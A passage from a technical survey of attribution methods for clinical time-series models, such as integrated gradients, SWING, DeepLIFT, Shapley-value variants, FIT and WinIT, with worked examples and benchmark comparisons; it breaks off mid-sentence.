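Hardt and colleagues computed these gradients on an LSTM, but a different model triggered the alerts. They note that the explanations may therefore not be faithful to the alerts. To explain its alerts, a hospital has to compute the gradients on the model that triggers them.

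Their other proposal, smoothed time derivatives, is the order-of-arrival method from the previous section, which gives each new reading the change $p_t - p_{t-1}$. It needs no gradients with respect to the readings. The penalty that the team added in retraining is

$$\eta\sum_t (p_t - p_{t-1})^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets its strength. With $\eta = 0.005$, the curve for one patient lost much of its noise and kept its shape, but the risks were lower overall. The team argued that this may not affect the explanations, which use only differences. Still, a hospital that had set its alert threshold on the old model would have to set it again.

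Smoothing does not help when the risk changes because older readings lose weight. Suppose the earlier recurrent model has a single-number state of 1 and $A = 0.8$. If the next input is zero, the state drops to 0.8 and the risk score falls from 0.5 to 0.32. The method would assign the whole drop of 0.18 to the new reading, even though it contributed nothing.

### Paths through realistic records

A path also passes through records that no patient could have. If the inputs are in their original units and the reference is all zeros, a heart rate of 120 becomes 30 a quarter of the way along, and every other reading shrinks by the same factor. Many models rescale each variable so that zero means an average value, which makes the intermediate records more realistic. But some networks, such as that of Bakumenko and colleagues, also take indicators of whether a value was measured. Halfway along the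 path, an indicator that should be 0 or 1 can be 0.5. The model was never trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may mean little.

Jang and colleagues also object that all readings shrink together along the path, so the relationships between them never change. If lactate doubles from 2 to 4, it still doubles when the readings are halved, from 1 to 2. The gradients along the path therefore don't show how the model would respond if one part of the pattern disappeared while the rest stayed.

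Their method, TIMING, keeps parts of the record at their real values while the rest moves from zero to its real values. Let $M$ be a grid of zeros and ones, with 1 for the cells that move and 0 for those that stay real. For one such grid, the attribution of variable $d$ at time $t$ is

$$\text{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x, M) = x_{t,d}\,M_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\alpha\, M\odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha,$$

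where $\odot$ multiplies the grids cell by cell. TIMING is the average of this quantity over many random grids in which the cell $(t,d)$ moves. The cells that stay real form segments, each a run of consecutive values of one variable, so that the model still sees stretches of genuine history.

Running a complete path for every random grid would be slow. Jang and colleagues proved that drawing a new grid at each point of a single path gives the same result on average. The procedure is then:

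1. Multiply the record by $\alpha$, starting near 0.
2. Pick random segments and restore their real values. The default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours, in a record of 32 variables over 48 hours.
3. Compute the gradient, and ignore it for the restored cells.
4. Increase $\alpha$ and repeat until the path is complete.
5. For each cell, average the gradients from the points where it was not restored, and multiply by its value.

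TIMING satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance (two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions), but not completeness. In the worked example, lactate gets 2 when lactate and heart rate both move. When lactate moves and heart rate stays at 120, the gradient for lactate is 1.5 throughout, so lactate gets 3. If both cases are equally likely, the average is 2.5. Heart rate also gets 2.5, so the total is 5 instead of the 4 that completeness requires. The attributions can therefore rank readings, but they can't be read as shares of the risk. The intermediate records also aren't fully realistic, because a restored segment can be right next to values close to zero.

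Kim and colleagues built the path from the patient's own history. Their method, SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), explains the change in a prediction between an earlier time $T_1$ and a later time $T_2$. A path starts at a lookback window that the model has already seen and moves through each successive window to its target. It moves in a straight line between neighbouring windows, so every intermediate value lies between two consecutive values of the same variable.

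The attribution along any path $\gamma$ generalises the earlier formula:

$$\phi^{\gamma}_{t,d} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial X_{t,d}}\,\frac{d\gamma_{t,d}(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

SWING combines four paths. Each begins at the window one step before $T_1$ or one step before $T_2$, and each ends at the window for $T_1$ or $T_2$. Writing $\gamma_{i,j}$ for the path from the window before $T_i$ to the window at $T_j$, the result is

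$$\phi^{\text{SWING}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(\phi^{\gamma_{i,2}} - \phi^{\gamma_{i,1}}\right).$$

Both paths inside the brackets start from the same window. The attributions along one path add up to the prediction at $T_2$ minus the starting prediction, and those along the other add up to the prediction at $T_1$ minus the same starting prediction. Subtracting the second sum from the first cancels the starting prediction and leaves exactly the change in prediction. SWING therefore satisfies completeness for changes. It also satisfies implementation invariance. Swapping $T_1$ and $T_2$ reverses the sign of every attribution, so the explanations of a fall and of the matching rise are consistent.

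For example, suppose the two-reading model from the previous section, whose score is 0.3 times the latest reading plus 0.1 times the previous one, receives the readings 2, 2, 1 and 4. We want to explain why the score rose from 0.5 to 1.3 when the 4 arrived. The windows are (2, 2) before $T_1$, (2, 1) at $T_1$ and (1, 4) at $T_2$. Each path compares the reading at a given position with the one in that position at the start.

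| Path | Reading of 1 | Reading of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) to (1, 4) | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| (2, 1) to (1, 4) | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| (2, 2) to (2, 1), subtracted | −0.3 | – |
| (2, 1) to itself, subtracted | 0 | – |
| SWING (half the total) | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The shares add up to the rise of 0.8. The new reading contributed 1.2 compared with zero and 0.9 compared with a carried-forward value. All of these figures are correct, but a display that shows one of them should name the comparison. SWING's comparison suits someone who wants to know what has just changed. If all readings have been constant for as long as the paths reach back, SWING attributes nothing to them, however abnormal they are.

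### Passing credit back through the layers

Two older methods work backwards through the network layer by layer instead of following a path. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced one of them, DeepLIFT. It runs the network on the patient's record and on the reference input, and measures how much each internal unit differs between the two runs. It then replaces each unit's slope with the difference in its output divided by the difference in its input, and multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers. For the fever curve, the output differs by nearly 1 over 4 degrees, so the ratio is about 0.25 per degree, whereas the gradient was 0.007. The attributions satisfy completeness and need only one backward pass.

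DeepLIFT is fast, but it can give different attributions for two networks that always give the same output, because the chain rule holds for slopes but not in general for the ratios DeepLIFT uses. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two such networks. For non-negative inputs, both return $x_1 - 1 - x_2$, or zero if that is negative, but one subtracts the 1 at an earlier stage. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for both. An auditor who knows only what a model predicts therefore cannot determine which attributions DeepLIFT will give.

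The basic rule can also overlook an input. If a unit returns the smaller of two values, the rule gives that value all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule that tracks positive and negative contributions separately.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, but it divides up the output itself and not a difference from a reference. Suppose unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and receives input from units $i$ with activations $a_i$ through weights $w_{ij}$. The basic rule passes on

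$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}a_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}a_i}R_j,$$

so each layer has the same total relevance as the next. Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020) used the method in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, which presents an early warning score called xAI-EWS. They trained it on 163,050 Danish hospital admissions to predict sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury. The model is a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the time axis, and it takes in hourly averages of 27 laboratory values and six vital signs over 24 hours.

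For one patient with a sepsis risk of 76.2%, xAI-EWS ranked a fast breathing rate, a fast pulse and a low albumin (a blood protein) highest. The relevance of the breathing rate and pulse rose as the prediction time approached, although the measurements themselves did not seem to rise. Lauritsen and colleagues took this to mean that the model gives more weight to recent values.

Their choice of rules limits what such a display can show. In the inner layers they passed relevance only along positive weights. This gives simpler pictures, but every reading gets either positive relevance or none, so the display cannot show that a reading lowered the risk. At the input layer they divided relevance in proportion to the squared weights, $w_{ij}^2$. This division ignores the readings' values, so a normal albumin and a fast pulse that feed the same unit split its relevance in fixed proportions. The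 values matter only through how strongly they activate the network's units. Doctors judged the quality of the explanations, which tests their plausibility but not their faithfulness.

Lauritsen and colleagues note that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT's basic rule, basic relevance propagation, and the gradient multiplied by the input would give identical results for a network built like theirs and a reference of zero. Such a network has no constant terms, and its units pass on positive values unchanged and block negative ones. Scaling all inputs up or down therefore scales the raw score by the same factor, so the gradient stays the same along the whole path from zero to the input. The equivalence does not extend to the positive-only rule they used.

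### What the methods need and what they cost

Most of these methods require the model's code and weights, which a hospital that buys predictions from a vendor may not have.

| Method | Access to the model | Computation per explanation | Attributions add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | One backward pass | No fixed total |
| Integrated gradients, including the temporal version | Gradients | Usually 20–300 backward passes | Risk minus the reference risk |
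| Smoothed time derivatives | Outputs only, but the model needs retraining | None beyond the usual predictions | Rise in risk |
| TIMING | Gradients | One backward pass per point on the path | No fixed total |
| SWING | Gradients, plus earlier windows | 50 points on each path | Prediction change |
| DeepLIFT | Every internal layer | One backward pass | Risk minus the reference risk |
| Relevance propagation | Every internal layer | One backward pass | The model's raw score |

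The need for rules that fit each type of layer was one reason why Bakumenko and colleagues preferred integrated gradients to relevance propagation.

Computing time is seldom an obstacle. Jang and colleagues report 0.04 seconds per record for TIMING. In tests by Kim and colleagues, SWING took 0.35 seconds and DeepLIFT 0.11. At 0.35 seconds each, explanations for all patients in a 50-bed unit would take about 18 seconds, which fits easily between updates every five minutes.

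A stricter limit is that gradient methods don't work for every type of model. The output of an ensemble of decision trees jumps when a reading crosses a threshold and is constant in between. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and averaging gradients along a path also gives zero. The most accurate model for circulatory failure in the Bern benchmark was such an ensemble, so none of the gradient methods in this section can explain it.

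## Sharing the credit with Shapley values

A tree ensemble has no useful gradient, but anyone who can run it can change a reading and see how much the prediction changes. The simplest such method replaces one reading at a time with its reference value and credits that reading with the resulting change. In the worked example, resetting either the lactate or the heart rate alone lowers the log-odds by 3, so the credits sum to 6 instead of the required 4. The extra 2 is the interaction between the two variables, which is counted twice because resetting either one removes all of it.

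When two measurements carry the same information, resetting them one at a time gives them too little credit rather than too much. Suppose a model adds 4 units if either the lactate or the heart rate is high, and both are high. Resetting one changes nothing because the other is still high, so neither gets any credit. Hospital records contain many near-duplicates, such as diastolic and mean blood pressure, or two heart rates taken an hour apart.

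### Averaging over every order

Both errors arise because the method tests each reading only while all the others are present. Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. Here the players are the readings, and the Shapley value also includes each reading's effect when some or all of the others are absent. To compute it, we start from the reference record, restore the patient's readings one by one in some order, and credit each with the resulting change in predicted risk. We then average each reading's credit over all possible orders.

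Let $N$ be the set of $n$ readings, and let $v(S)$ be the prediction when the readings in the subset $S$ have the patient's values and the rest are absent. The Shapley value of reading $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the readings in $S$ come before $i$. Two readings can be ordered in only two ways, so the worked example needs four predictions.

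| Order | Lactate (log-odds) | Heart rate (log-odds) | Lactate (probability) | Heart rate (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 1 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Heart rate first | 3 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The averages add up to the required 4 units of log-odds, or 0.68 in probability. In the model with duplicated information, whichever reading is added first gets 4 units and the other gets none, so each gets 2 on average.

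Integrated gradients also gave 2 and 2 in log-odds. The two methods agree when the interaction is a plain product, but not in general. If the interaction had the form $L^2H$, lactate would get two thirds of the credit for it under integrated gradients and half under the Shapley value. Integrated gradients depends on how the prediction changes along a path. The Shapley value depends only on the predictions for the mixed records, so it works for tree ensembles and for a vendor's model that a hospital can run but not inspect.

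Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values of model predictions and justified their use by three properties. The first, local accuracy, is another name for completeness. Missingness means that an input absent from the patient's own record gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if the model changes and responds at least as strongly to lactate as before, whichever other readings are present, lactate's attribution must not fall.

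Lundberg and Lee state that only Shapley values have all three properties. Strictly, uniqueness requires a fourth property, that two readings with the same effect in every combination get the same attribution. Without it, Shapley values are not the only solution, because crediting readings in order of arrival also has the first three properties, and it gives 1 and 3 in the worked example. Young's 1985 game-theory result, which underlies the theorem, includes such a requirement, but Lundberg and Lee treat it as redundant.

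Uniqueness also depends on the rule chosen for absent readings. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states the uniqueness claim for one model, one record and one simplification function, which turns a list of present and absent inputs into a complete record. A different function gives different Shapley values with the same properties.

### Estimating the values for 1,440 readings

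A record with 48 hourly values of 30 variables has 1,440 players. An exact calculation would need a prediction for each of their roughly $10^{433}$ subsets.

Sampling avoids most of this work. The software restores the readings one at a time in a random order, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages these changes over many orders. One order takes 1,441 predictions, and its credits always add up to the correct total, but the individual credits vary between orders. In the worked example, lactate gets 1 or 3 with equal chance, so its typical error is 1 unit after one order, 0.2 after 25 and 0.1 after 100.

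Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces the orders with a regression. It draws random subsets, computes the prediction for each, and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per reading. Each subset $S$ has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

With these weights, and with all subsets included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Subsets that contain very few or nearly all of the readings get the most weight, because they show most directly what a reading does alone or adds when included last. The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, which forces the coefficients to add up to the correct total. In the worked example, the two coefficients must sum to 4. Each should also be as close as possible to 1, the amount by which each variable alone raises the log-odds, so the best fit is 2 each.

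LIME, an older method, fits a similar local formula but sets its weights by rule of thumb, so its coefficients need not add up to any particular total. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer predictions than sampling orders did to reach similar accuracy. Kernel SHAP still has to estimate 1,440 coefficients, and it draws only a tiny fraction of all subsets.

### Fewer and larger players

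The other remedy is to reduce the number of players, and a coarser time grid is one way to do so. *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality* (Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee, 2021) applies SHAP to networks that predict death in intensive care from seven vital signs and 16 laboratory variables. It uses one value per hour for the vital signs but one per eight hours for the laboratory variables, which matches how often staff measure them. Over 48 hours, such a grid has 432 cells, compared with 1,104 if every variable has an hourly value.

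A recurrent network's hidden state carries information from earlier time steps. If the explainer changes only the latest step and leaves the hidden state as it was, the latest step gets all the credit, even when the prediction depends heavily on earlier ones. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) points out that an earlier study explained predictions of death in intensive care this way. TimeSHAP instead extends Kernel SHAP to the whole sequence and replaces absent values with averages from the training data. A player can be one time step with all its variables, or one variable with its entire history. TimeSHAP can also score single cells (one variable at one time step), but only where both the variable and the time step are important, and it combines the remaining cells into larger groups.

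TimeSHAP shortens long histories by merging old steps into one player. To choose which steps to merge, it splits the sequence into an older and a newer block, starting just before the latest step and moving the split back one step at a time. Each split has only two players, so four predictions give their exact Shapley values. TimeSHAP stops once the older block's Shapley value falls below a set tolerance, and merges the steps in that block.

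Bento and colleagues tested this on a model that detects when fraudsters take over bank accounts. With a tolerance of 0.025, the median sequence shrank from 138.5 events to 14. Their budget of 32,000 subsets covers every subset of up to about 15 players, so the proportion of sequences with exact values rose from 10% to 58%. The estimates for the remaining sequences were still noisy. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of the Shapley values was 0.98 times their mean, down from 1.71 times without merging, so an analyst who reran the explanation could get noticeably different numbers.

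Old events had little influence on the fraud model, so merging them lost little detail. In a patient with a chronic disease, merging could hide important old readings. The tolerance applies to the older block's total, so a reading that raised the predicted risk and another that lowered it by the same amount could cancel out and both be missed.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapted TimeSHAP to intensive care patients at a hospital in Madrid. The network estimates at every time step whether a patient has acquired bacteria that resist several drugs, and the adapted method explains each estimate. The important factors included earlier cultures without resistant bacteria and patterns of antibiotic use.

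A player can also combine several variables over a stretch of time. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, build such players in three steps:

1. Measure how strongly each pair of variables depends on each other in the training data, including nonlinear dependence, and cluster the variables into groups.
2. For each group, look for times in the patient's record when the distribution of its values shifts, and cut the record there.
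3. Treat each group in each resulting segment as one player, and estimate the Shapley values by sampling orders.

For ten-second electrocardiograms with 12 leads, this reduces 12,000 cells to about 32 players. The groups make sense, since neighbouring chest leads, such as V2 and V3, end up together. In a hospital record, diastolic and mean blood pressure would probably share a group too, so they would not take up two places in a list of three reasons.

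Kim and Park report that their method did better than five other SHAP methods in a deletion test on each of four datasets, but only one dataset, of electrocardiograms, was medical. They also planted known patterns in artificial data, and their method recovered the right cells 24% better than the runner-up. Kim and Park acknowledge that this test may favour their method, because the planted patterns were themselves groups of variables over segments of time. Hospital records would also be harder to cut into segments. An electrocardiogram lead has 1,000 values in ten seconds, whereas a lactate series may have six measured values in two days, with copies of them filling the gaps.

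### DeltaSHAP: only the newest readings

DeltaSHAP goes furthest in reducing the number of players. It explains the effect of the latest readings on the current prediction, so only readings that are new at the latest step can receive credit. The procedure of Kim and colleagues is:

1. Compute the current prediction, and a second prediction from the same history without the newest readings. The difference between them, $\Delta$, is the change to explain.
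2. List the variables that staff measured at the latest step. These are the players.
3. Draw 25 random orders of the players.
4. In each order, add the new readings one at a time. Forward fill those not yet added, and credit each reading with the change when it enters.
5. Average the credits and rescale them so that they sum to $\Delta$.

Credits can be positive or negative, so a recovering patient's explanation shows which results lowered the predicted risk. The rescaling should make very little difference, because the credits in each ordering already sum to $\Delta$.

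In the worked example, if staff measure both variables again at noon, there are two players. Lactate gets zero and heart rate gets 3 units, as in the earlier comparison with 08:00. If the laboratory does not repeat the lactate at noon, heart rate is the only player and gets the 3 units without any sampling.

Kim and colleagues tested DeltaSHAP with an LSTM on two tasks: predicting deterioration within 24 hours in MIMIC-III, and sepsis within 12 hours in the PhysioNet data. They removed the quarter of new readings that each method ranked highest and measured how far the predictions moved. On MIMIC-III, DeltaSHAP scored 22.59, in ten-thousandths of probability, and the next best method, DeepLIFT, scored 13.95, which gives the 62% improvement reported in the abstract. The lead on sepsis was smaller, 3.68 to 3.27. DeltaSHAP came first on ten of the twelve scores across the two datasets. Other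 methods came first on the remaining two, which measure the loss of predictive accuracy.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the forward filling. Filling absent readings with zeros instead lowered the score on MIMIC-III from about 22.6 to 8.49, well below DeepLIFT's. Using a single random order instead of 25 lowered it only to 22.14, so averaging over orders added very little. The test also forward fills the readings it removes, which suits a method that defines absence the same way. The results therefore support forward filling as a match for this test, but give less evidence about whether Shapley averaging is useful for new readings.

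The paper also includes examples from individual patients. DeltaSHAP highlighted a drop in oxygen saturation from 92% to 60% in one patient and a recovery from 60% to 98% in another. Both explanations are plausible, but a simple list of the largest changes would probably have included the same readings.

DeltaSHAP leaves out the delayed effects of older readings, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A fever may affect a network's prediction only after several more hours of data, but the fever reading is a player only at the step when it arrives. If a step brings no new measurements, there are no players and $\Delta$ is zero, even if the displayed risk has changed.

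### What it means for a reading to be absent

So far, an absent reading has taken a single substitute value, such as the reference patient's or the last one measured. Lundberg and Lee define absence differently. They take $v(S)$ to be the average prediction over patients who share the known readings:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

This is the conditional version: it draws the absent values given the known ones. It requires knowing how every reading depends on every other, so Lundberg and Lee simplify it by assuming that the readings are independent. The absent values then come from other patients, regardless of what is known about this one:

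$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{N\setminus S})\big].$$

This is the marginal version. Replacing absent values with each variable's average is a further shortcut, exact only if the model is linear. In either version, the attributions explain how the prediction differs from the average prediction, rather than from one reference patient's prediction.

The two versions can differ on whether a variable gets any credit. Suppose the log-odds are $-3 + L$, so the model does not use heart rate. Half of all patients have $L = H = 0$ and the other half have $L = H = 2$. The average prediction is −2, and a patient with $L = H = 2$ gets −1, which leaves 1 unit to divide. With marginal absence, lactate gets the whole unit, because changing the heart rate never changes the prediction. With conditional absence, each variable gets half. A heart rate of 120 ($H = 2$) implies a lactate of 3 ($L = 2$),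 so knowing only the heart rate raises the expected prediction from −2 to −1.

Marginal absence therefore suits an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses. But it mixes values from different patients, and the result may be unlike anything in the training data. In this example, it creates patients with a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 80, although no such patients exist. Such mixtures are common in time series. If a patient's heart rate is 120 at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00, marginal absence may replace the 11:00 value with another patient's 75. The attribution then includes the model's response to a sudden one-hour drop.

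Conditional absence would fill that hour with a value near 120. The record stays realistic, but the middle reading gets little credit because the neighbouring readings nearly determine it. This method also needs a second model to supply the missing values, and any errors in that model affect the attributions. Forward filling is a crude form of conditional absence that predicts each absent value from the same variable's previous value.

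If a network also receives missingness indicators, the analyst must decide whether removing a lactate reading also switches its indicator to "not measured". If it does, the reading's credit includes the effect of having ordered the test. Otherwise, the credit covers only the result.

### Survival predictions

The choice between marginal and conditional absence made a measurable difference in models of survival over months or years. Such a model predicts the probability that the patient is still free of some event at each future time, and updates this curve after every visit. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) divides the patient's history into time bins, treats each variable in each bin as a player, and computes separate Shapley values for each future time.

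DynSHAP has two marginal versions, one based on sampled orders and one on Kernel SHAP, and a conditional version called Temporal DynSHAP. The conditional version fits linear regressions that predict each variable from all variables in the previous bin, then replaces absent values with these predictions plus random noise. Because the regressions only predict forwards in time, a known result at a later visit does not help estimate an absent value at an earlier one.

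Anokhina and colleagues compared the versions on artificial records of 2,000 patients, which included a biomarker whose values depended strongly on earlier ones. They trained two existing survival networks, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit, and computed the correct attributions from the known process that generated the data. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each method.

| Method | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
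|---|---|---|
| Temporal DynSHAP (conditional) | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Kernel DynSHAP (marginal) | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random noise | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

Conditional sampling halved the error for DySurv but doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did no better than random noise on this measure, though it did beat noise on average absolute error. The failure is striking because the test favoured conditional sampling. The correct attributions also used conditional absence, but with the true distributions instead of fitted ones. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear relations between visits. In another check, on a simple linear model with independent data, the marginal versions were almost exact, while the conditional version made errors of about 0.05, probably because its regressions had picked up chance relations in the data.

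In real data from patients with a liver disease, the choice between the marginal and conditional versions changed which visits seemed to provide the important information. For Dynamic-DeepHit, the marginal version gave almost all the credit to the last visit, while the conditional version gave more to earlier ones. Nobody knows the correct attributions for these patients, so the more even spread of credit is not evidence of a better explanation.

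Nguyen and Guilloux also define absence conditionally in the formulas for DynSurvX, the method that picks out important variables before dividing their histories into intervals. But the software uses marginal approximations, which they warn can create unrealistic records when variables depend strongly on each other. They leave conditional estimates to future work.

DynSurvX was tested on simulated patients whose risk followed a known equation, from which the importance of each variable and period could be derived. Its attributions came closest to these derived values for CoxSig, the most accurate of the three survival models. For Dynamic-DeepHit, DynSurvX found the most important variable but gave more weight to recent readings, and for DySurv it spread the importance more widely. These differences don't necessarily count against DynSurvX, because a less accurate model may have learned something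 other than the equation, and a faithful explanation should show what the model learned.

On real breast cancer records, the three models were about equally accurate, but their explanations differed. CoxSig and Dynamic-DeepHit relied mostly on two blood tumour markers, CEA and CA15-3. DySurv relied more on CEA, less on CA15-3, and somewhat on several fixed characteristics. CoxSig relied most on early and recent measurements, Dynamic-DeepHit mainly on recent ones, and DySurv about equally on all periods. A doctor who switched models could therefore get a similar survival estimate but a different explanation of which results it depended on.

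## Scoring the information in a new reading, and learning which readings to keep

Shapley values average a reading's effect over many combinations of present and absent readings. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduced Feature Importance in Time (FIT), which scores a new reading using only one combination, the patient's past plus that reading. FIT treats the reading as important if the model predicts almost the same risk from this partial record as from the full one.

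### How much of the shift one reading reproduces

FIT compares predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. For a yes-or-no outcome with risk $p$ and an approximation $q$, it is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two risks are equal and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

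Let $p_t$ be the current risk, $p_{t-1}$ the risk one step earlier, and $p_t^S$ the risk when the model has the past and, from the latest step, only the reading $S$. The score is

$$I(S,t) = \text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) - \text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_t^S).$$

The first term is the total shift in the prediction, and the second is the part that $S$ leaves unexplained. Suppose new lactate and heart rate readings raise a patient's risk from 10% to 60%. With the lactate alone, the risk would be 50%, and with the heart rate alone, 15%. The table gives the results in nats, rounded after the calculation.

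| Known from the latest step | Risk | Unexplained shift | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0.751 | – |
| Lactate only | 50% | 0.020 | 0.731 |
| Heart rate only | 15% | 0.530 | 0.220 |
| Both | 60% | 0 | 0.751 |

The individual scores add up to 0.951, more than the total shift, so they are not shares of it. They can also add up to less than the shift. In the two-variable model from the earlier sections, the risk rises from 4.7% to 73.1%, a shift of 1.66 nats. If absent readings take the reference patient's values, lactate and heart rate each score only 0.65, because neither triggers the interaction on its own. FIT can score a set of readings together, and lactate and heart rate as a pair score the full 1.66.

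The score doesn't show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk. Suppose a recovering patient's risk falls from 90% to 40%, and would have fallen to 50% with the new lactate reading alone and to 85% with the new heart rate alone. These are the figures from the first example with death and survival swapped. The KL divergence treats the two outcomes alike, so lactate again scores 0.731 and heart rate 0.220.

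A negative score here means that the reading alone would move the prediction away from its final value. If the heart rate alone would have lowered the first patient's risk from 10% to 5%, its score would be −0.394, because the final prediction is 60%. An equally reassuring heart rate in a patient whose risk is falling would usually score above zero. If the risk has not changed since the last step, no reading can score above zero, however ill the patient is.

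To calculate $p_t^S$, FIT fills in the readings it treats as unobserved. It uses a generator, a second network that learns from past records to predict the next values of all variables and how they vary together. FIT fixes the observed reading, draws the others from the generator's distribution, runs the risk model on each completed record, and averages the results. In a simulated test, FIT scored 0.72 with the generator and 0.53 when it carried the last values forward instead, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Like conditional Shapley values, FIT can credit a variable the model ignores if that variable helps the generator predict values the model does use.

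### What FIT's tests could detect

Tonekaboni and colleagues built three artificial datasets in which they knew which readings mattered. The table shows a precision-recall score, which is high only if those readings rank near the top.

| Test | Correct answer | FIT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike: the outcome switches on at the first spike in one of three variables | That first spike | 0.866 | 0.932 |
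| State: a hidden state decides which variable drives the outcome | The relevant variable when the state changes | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Switch-feature: the same idea with three states and smoother series | The relevant variable when the state changes | 0.159 | 0.048 |

The spike test checks whether a method can ignore irrelevant spikes. FIT did worse on it than augmented feature occlusion, a simpler method that replaces a value with random values of the same variable from the data. Gradient methods also highlighted spikes that came after the outcome had switched.

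FIT clearly outperformed the other methods on the other two tests, though its scores were low. Gradient methods often found the right variable but highlighted it for as long as the state lasted. This counted as an error because the correct answer was only the moment of change, which is also what FIT is designed to detect.

The clinical tests used MIMIC-III records, replacing the highest-ranked readings with the previous value of the same variable and measuring how much worse the model then ranked patients by risk. In predicting death within 48 hours, replacing the top 5% of readings lowered the ranking score by nearly the same amount for FIT (0.046) and DeepLIFT (0.045). Replacing the top 50 readings per patient gave FIT a larger lead, 0.133 to 0.095, but this test included only patients whose risk had changed sharply, which favors a method like FIT that explains changes in risk.

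On a second task, predicting the need for ventilation or drugs that raise blood pressure, FIT ranked sixth of seven methods when 50 readings were removed per patient. Its drop was 0.050, compared with 0.072 for the best method. FIT was also slow, taking about 1.8 seconds per 48-hour record, compared with 0.03 seconds for DeepLIFT.

### Credit for delayed effects

FIT credits a reading only for its effect on the prediction at the step when it arrives, so a fever that changes the model's prediction only two hours later gets no credit. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) presents WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), which also counts a reading's effect on later predictions.

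Removing one old reading and checking the later prediction isn't enough, because the next readings of the same variable contain much of the same information. WinIT therefore compares two longer removals. Let $i_a^b$ be the size of the change in the prediction at time $b$ when a generator replaces all of a variable's values from time $a$ to time $b$. The credit of the reading at time $a$ is

$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b \quad (a < b), \qquad I(b,b) = i_b^b.$$

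For example, a patient's risk at 12:00 is 60%, and the record has hourly lactate values.

| Lactate removed | Risk at 12:00 | Change (points) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 12:00 | 20% | 40 | 35 for the 10:00 reading |
| 11:00 to 12:00 | 55% | 5 | 3 for the 11:00 reading |
| 12:00 only | 58% | 2 | 2 for the 12:00 reading |

The credits add up to 40 points, the effect of removing all three lactates. This always holds within one variable because the intermediate terms cancel, but not across the whole record, where the effects of different variables can overlap or interact.

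WinIT then averages each reading's credit over the predictions in a window of $N$ steps, starting when the reading arrives. The average is a useful summary of a completed stay. But to explain an alert at 12:00, it makes more sense to use only the credits for the 12:00 prediction, because the later predictions don't exist yet.

Leung and colleagues tested this with a version of the spike data in which the outcome began two steps after the spike. FIT's precision-recall score fell from 0.803 to 0.002, while WinIT's hardly changed, from 1.0 to 0.996. DeepLIFT also performed well despite the delay, scoring 0.883. WinIT needed a window of at least three steps, and longer windows made little difference. With real patients, nobody knows the delay in advance, and computing time grows in proportion to the window's length.

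On MIMIC-III, removing the 50 readings that WinIT ranked highest lowered the model's ranking score by 0.099, while removing FIT's top 50 lowered it by 0.073. Removing a reading also replaced every later value of the same variable, so a method that picked early readings changed more of the record. WinIT still came first in a test that limited this effect.

### Searching for a small set of readings

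FIT and WinIT score one variable at a time. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, instead searched for a small set of readings that together preserve the prediction. Their method, Dynamask, gives each reading a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the reading alone, and a value of 0 replaces it with a blurred version. One of the three blurring rules is

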